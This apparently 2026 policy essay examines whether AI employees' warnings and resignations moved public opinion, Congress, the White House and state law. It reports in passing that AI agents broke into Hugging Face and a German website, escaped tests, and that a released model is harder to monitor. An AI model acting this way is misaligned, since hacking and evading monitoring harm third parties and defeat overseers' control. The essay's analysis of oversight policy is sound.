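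Readers can't check the claims that would matter most to a regulator, because the article doesn't identify the models, the tests they failed or the people who wanted to release them anyway. It is also unclear how many of the sources work at the two companies, since Mills refers to sources both inside and outside them. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 1,000. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 863 signatories from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they asked for a way to slow down, a much milder request than withholding a model or stopping training.

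Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one, unless most of them heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues. People who talk to reporters about safety are also likely to be more worried than those who don't. The article is therefore strong evidence that there was a serious debate, but weaker evidence of which side had more support.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic also cited a delay in the early training of a recent model, which had given the company time to improve security.

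Advertising is an unlikely motive for sources who wanted to stop training altogether. It is a somewhat more plausible motive for the companies' replies, because each company could present the alarm as proof of its own caution, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's point about internal models deserves more attention than it got. One proposal in the article is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only what they produce. Customers would face fewer direct risks, but outsiders could no longer test the models. The public would depend even more on employees to learn what the models could do.

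### Documents and anonymous accounts as grounds for official action

Officials need less evidence to ask a question than to punish a company. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting based on an anonymous account, which was reasonable because a meeting does little harm to a company. A fine based on the same account would be unfair, since OpenAI could not question the witness or see what the witness had seen.

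The table compares what each disclosure offered an investigator.

| Disclosure | Who spoke | What outsiders could examine | What an official could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about the Tumbler Ridge shooter | Unnamed people | OpenAI's letter, which confirmed the review and the ban | The reviewers' recommendations and the final decision |
| Warnings about testing | Two unnamed employees | Press accounts of the emails | The emails and the executives' replies |
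| Dismissal of the researchers | Three named people | Their open letter and OpenAI's statement | The investigation file and the rules on talking to evaluators |
| Fears about unreleased models | More than two dozen unnamed people | Companies' published assessments and staff's public remarks | Test results, once officials know which models to ask about |

A named witness can testify under oath and answer follow-up questions, but may be mistaken or have a motive to exaggerate. A document records what people wrote before they knew how events would turn out. The two employees' emails are therefore better evidence about OpenAI's testing than the researchers' letter is about their dismissals, even though the researchers gave their names. The strongest evidence comes from a witness who brings documents, as Frances Haugen did in 2021.

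Leaked documents can be selective, but an official can correct for this by obtaining the whole exchange, so it makes sense to treat a leaked document as a guide to what to request.

When a company confirms the main facts, officials have less need to know who leaked them. OpenAI acknowledged within days that it had reviewed and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, so ministers could argue about that decision instead of who leaked it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed which internal models its staff fear. A legislator who read the Axios report could still ask each company to list the models it had held back for safety reasons and to say whether any employee had objected to training them.

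## Public attention, opinion and official action: what changed after employees spoke

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best test so far of whether an employee can influence a whole country as well as a company or a committee. News of it reached far more people than earlier warnings from inside the industry, when pollsters were already asking about AI and Congress was drafting bills. But AI incidents, press investigations and statements by chief executives came within days of the resignation, so its effect is hard to isolate.

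### How much attention the resignation attracted

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Lichtenberg compares it with a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, so Coxon's drew nearly 28 times as many. A view is counted whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so these totals include repeat views and people who scrolled past without reading.

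*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the newsletter. Hiscott and Hendrycks were writing on 15 September, too early to know whether the surge would last. Congress was still debating AI risk in December, but by then dismissals, lawsuits and new bills had given people other reasons to think about it.

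Search data can mislead people looking for the effect of a single event. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and fell back on 2 August, according to the online discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*. One participant suggested a European Commission consultation as the cause, but it opened the day after the jump. If a well-known researcher had resigned on 4 June, many people would have attributed the increase to the resignation.

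Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones mainly because of its timing. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so many were already suspicious of the industry. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that earlier warnings didn't spread because the public was less receptive, and that this changed as AI made breakthroughs and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

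The number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, classifies the event as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

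### What happened to public opinion

More Americans were connecting AI with human extinction well before Coxon resigned. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has asked the same open question since 2022. It invites people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

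| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

An open question is useful here because it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. But the Observatory surveyed only about 300 people at a time and recruited them through a website that pays participants. Even if we treat them as random samples, the latest rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The figure in the next survey would have to reach about 42% before we could be confident that awareness had changed since August, and the existing trend would add roughly a percentage point a month even if Coxon had no effect. A survey of this size would therefore detect only a very large effect.

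By contrast, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on how to talk about AI, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both results can be true, since people can hear about a danger more often and worry about it less. They also come from different questions asked in different countries, so neither can establish how Coxon's resignation affected American opinion.

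In a poll taken soon after the resignation, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). In another poll from the same period, 60% of voters wanted the United States to slow AI development for safety even if China got ahead. Without earlier polls that used the same wording, we can't tell from these figures how many people had recently changed their minds.

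The second poll also found that 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, so most voters don't seem to regard the warnings purely as advertising. The question was about executives, though, and voters may trust an engineer who gives up a job more than they trust a chief executive. They may also believe the dangers are real without trusting the industry to manage them.

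Alarm about AI had not made it a leading election issue. The pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) points out that organised interests and institutions tend to decide policy on issues that few voters put first. A senator may lose very little by ignoring a concern that 60% of voters share if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

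Some candidates did respond. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, called for slower AI development while President Donald Trump was attacking the idea. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* judged that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed regulation. Those candidates may have won for other reasons, such as the cost of living, which Democrats had made their main theme.

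### Who cited employees as a reason to act

Campaigners were quicker than legislators to cite employees' accounts. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders that the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. The organisations ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also signed, published the letter (ARI, 2026).

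They had three main demands:

- the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards;
- independent specialists should evaluate advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it; and
- states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

The campaigners used insiders' statements to argue for regulation, but their minimum terms did not include protection for future insiders. They mentioned whistleblower protection only near the end, among other measures that deserved attention.

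Members of Congress mostly cited what AI systems had done. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, for example, concerned the break-in by its AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan had come to support an earlier AI bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LawAI. Anthropic itself had announced those abilities. The clearest exception is the October letter from Representative Greg Casar and 19 colleagues, which cited dismissals at OpenAI and warnings that its employees had emailed.

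The timing also limits how much credit Coxon can receive, because members of Congress had introduced or announced three AI bills before Coxon's posts. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two days later, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of their FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By 4 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026).

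### Deadlock in Congress and an accord at the White House

Coxon's resignation may have helped a Senate bill for a few days. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was already working on the bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Gold's sources thought they might introduce it the following week.

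The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have let officials block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry regulate itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

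Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as a "conspiracy" on 14 September, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The most-viewed warning in the industry's history apparently did not move Congress to act, because two weeks later the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that no committee would take up the bill before the November election.

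That report appeared on 29 September. The same day, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, which six AI companies signed. The administration later gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither voters nor Congress got to approve the accord. It is voluntary, so its main effect on the public depends on whether companies comply and whether anyone publishes the auditors' findings.

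Employees probably contributed to the pressure for an accord, but they weren't the only source. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter shows that the White House had an AI framework by mid-August, when it decided not to publish it. The companies' chief executives were also asking for government action. And AI was a major subject at the United Nations and at Trump's summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*).

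California got further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Legislators had probably passed both bills before Coxon resigned, because they normally finish voting by the end of August in election years.

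### What the late 2026 bills would give the public

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | How the government would control them |
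|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

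SAFE AI is the strongest of the three, and the only one that directly limits the pace of development. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, which would reduce the secrecy around internal models. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

The sponsors' stated reasons for SAFE AI point only partly to employees. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs on models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Beyer cites recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Those experts could include Coxon and his former colleagues, but also academics who have never worked at an AI company.

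Officials would hold most of the power under all three bills. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text lets victims sue, a hospital could sue the developer of a rogue agent that damaged its network, without waiting for a regulator. Binding standards could give the public another role, because federal agencies must usually invite comments before issuing such rules, though they don't usually do so before deciding whether a company may release a particular product.

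The public could also comment while members of Congress were still writing the bills. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments from the public and experts on the draft that FRONTIER grew out of. Beyer also invited feedback on SAFE AI, though he mentioned experts and safety leaders in particular. The sponsors did not have to follow any of the advice they received.

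None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which was one of the coalition's demands in September. This is a change from the Senate draft and the Great American AI Act, but we can't credit the coalition or the employees it cited for all of it. Obernolte, who had wanted federal law to override state rules, is not a formal sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats also won control of Congress in November, so supporters of state laws would soon have more bargaining power.

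### Lawsuits, protests and ballot measures

The public has had its clearest successes against data centres. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a tally that Lichtenberg cites. Some town hall meetings had to move outdoors to fit everyone, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes protests across the country in July.

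None of this required a whistleblower, because residents can see a building site, read their electricity bills, and object at a public hearing before the council issues a permit. Companies train models without a public hearing, so even if an employee reveals that a dangerous training run is under way, the public still needs somewhere to object to it.

A court is one such place. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting draws on what reporters learned about OpenAI's internal decisions, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. The companies had already disclosed several break-ins by their agents, so plaintiffs did not need an employee to reveal those. An insider would be more useful for showing that managers knew about a danger beforehand.

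An insider who speaks publicly can help a lawsuit that is already under way. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023. In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly that he thought the company's use of copyrighted material to train ChatGPT broke the law. The newspaper's lawyers then named him as someone likely to have relevant documents, but he died in November 2024, before he could testify.

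No ballot measure based on an employee's disclosure appears to have reached voters by December 2026. Such a measure could bind a company more firmly than a petition, but getting it on the ballot takes time and money. Its backers would also need to turn a technical complaint into a yes-or-no question that millions of people could answer.

Petitions are easier to organise but also easier to ignore. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risks that Anthropic was taking, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Investors could already read Evan Hubinger's warnings, but evidently many either doubted the danger or thought the shares were worth buying anyway.

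### Separating the causes of September's reaction

The timeline shows why nobody can simply compare opinion in August with opinion in October and credit the difference to Coxon.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its earlier models |
| 4 September | Reuters reveals that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May |
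| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal asks OpenAI for records, and OpenAI urges members of Congress to pass a safety law |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman support slower development |
| 16 September | The coalition writes to the Senate |
| 29 September | The *New York Times* reports that OpenAI executives had dismissed two employees' warnings, and the White House announces its accord |

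The days from 9 to 11 September are the most informative, because Coxon had spoken and the chief executives had not yet replied. A pollster who had asked the same question every day could compare those three days with the week before and the week after. Coxon is very likely the main reason for the burst of attention in those days, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post already had more than 110 million views on 9 September. But his colleagues' replies and Blumenthal's letter came in the same three days, so even daily polls couldn't measure the effect of the resignation alone.

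Earlier events allow a rougher comparison. Leike's resignation in 2024, before AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, attracted far less attention. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced two frontier AI bills in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though no employee had made a comparable warning. These cases suggest that incidents were enough to prompt bills, and that a resignation attracted enormous attention only after incidents had made its warning plausible. However, we have only one or two cases of each kind, and opposition to data centres had also grown in the meantime.

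Researchers could test this combined effect by randomly assigning people to read about an AI break-in, a resignation, both or neither. As an invented example, suppose support for regulation was 50% among people who read neither story, 58% with the break-in alone, 53% with the resignation alone and 68% with both. Separately, the stories would raise support by 8 and 3 points, or 11 in total, but together they would raise it by 18. The extra 7 points would come from the combination and couldn't be attributed to either story alone.

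To explain what legislators did, researchers would need dated drafts of the Senate bill and the staff's notes rather than an experiment like this. Coxon can't have put the duty to prevent harm in the bill if it was already in the draft on 7 September, but his influence would be much more likely if it first appeared on 10 September with a note about calls from constituents. Congressional offices could also release counts of calls and letters about AI, which would show whether the people who saw the post then contacted their representatives.

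### Whether citizens are only spectators

The attention may have given more power to officials and companies than to citizens. OpenAI was lobbying Congress the day after Coxon's posts. "The AI policy window is open, for now," its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that day. "We intend to use it." An ex-employee's posts had thus given one of the companies he criticised a chance to shape the law. The White House accord was between the president and the companies, while most of the public, as Forlini complained, felt unsettled and unsure what to do.

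David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspected that the chief executives wanted rules that would suit them. He said they should slow down without first asking for regulation. He was right that the companies didn't need permission to slow down, but a voluntary slowdown would leave citizens with even less control than a law would, because the companies could end it whenever they liked.

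Supporters of disclosure can reply that citizens usually govern complicated industries through representatives. Voters can't inspect a model any more than they can inspect an aircraft engine, so they need officials who can. A commerce secretary who answers to an elected president is more accountable to them than a chief executive who answers to a board. Voters may also have more influence than a poll ranking suggests, because Republicans in close races broke with Trump's position before the election.

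This reply is convincing only if voters can find out what the officials do. If the SAFE AI Act became law, a government evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the commerce secretary might still let the company release it. Voters couldn't punish that decision if nobody published the finding. Congress could require the Commerce Department to publish a summary of each test and its reasons for allowing a release, with dangerous details removed. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on an evaluator risking their career to speak out.
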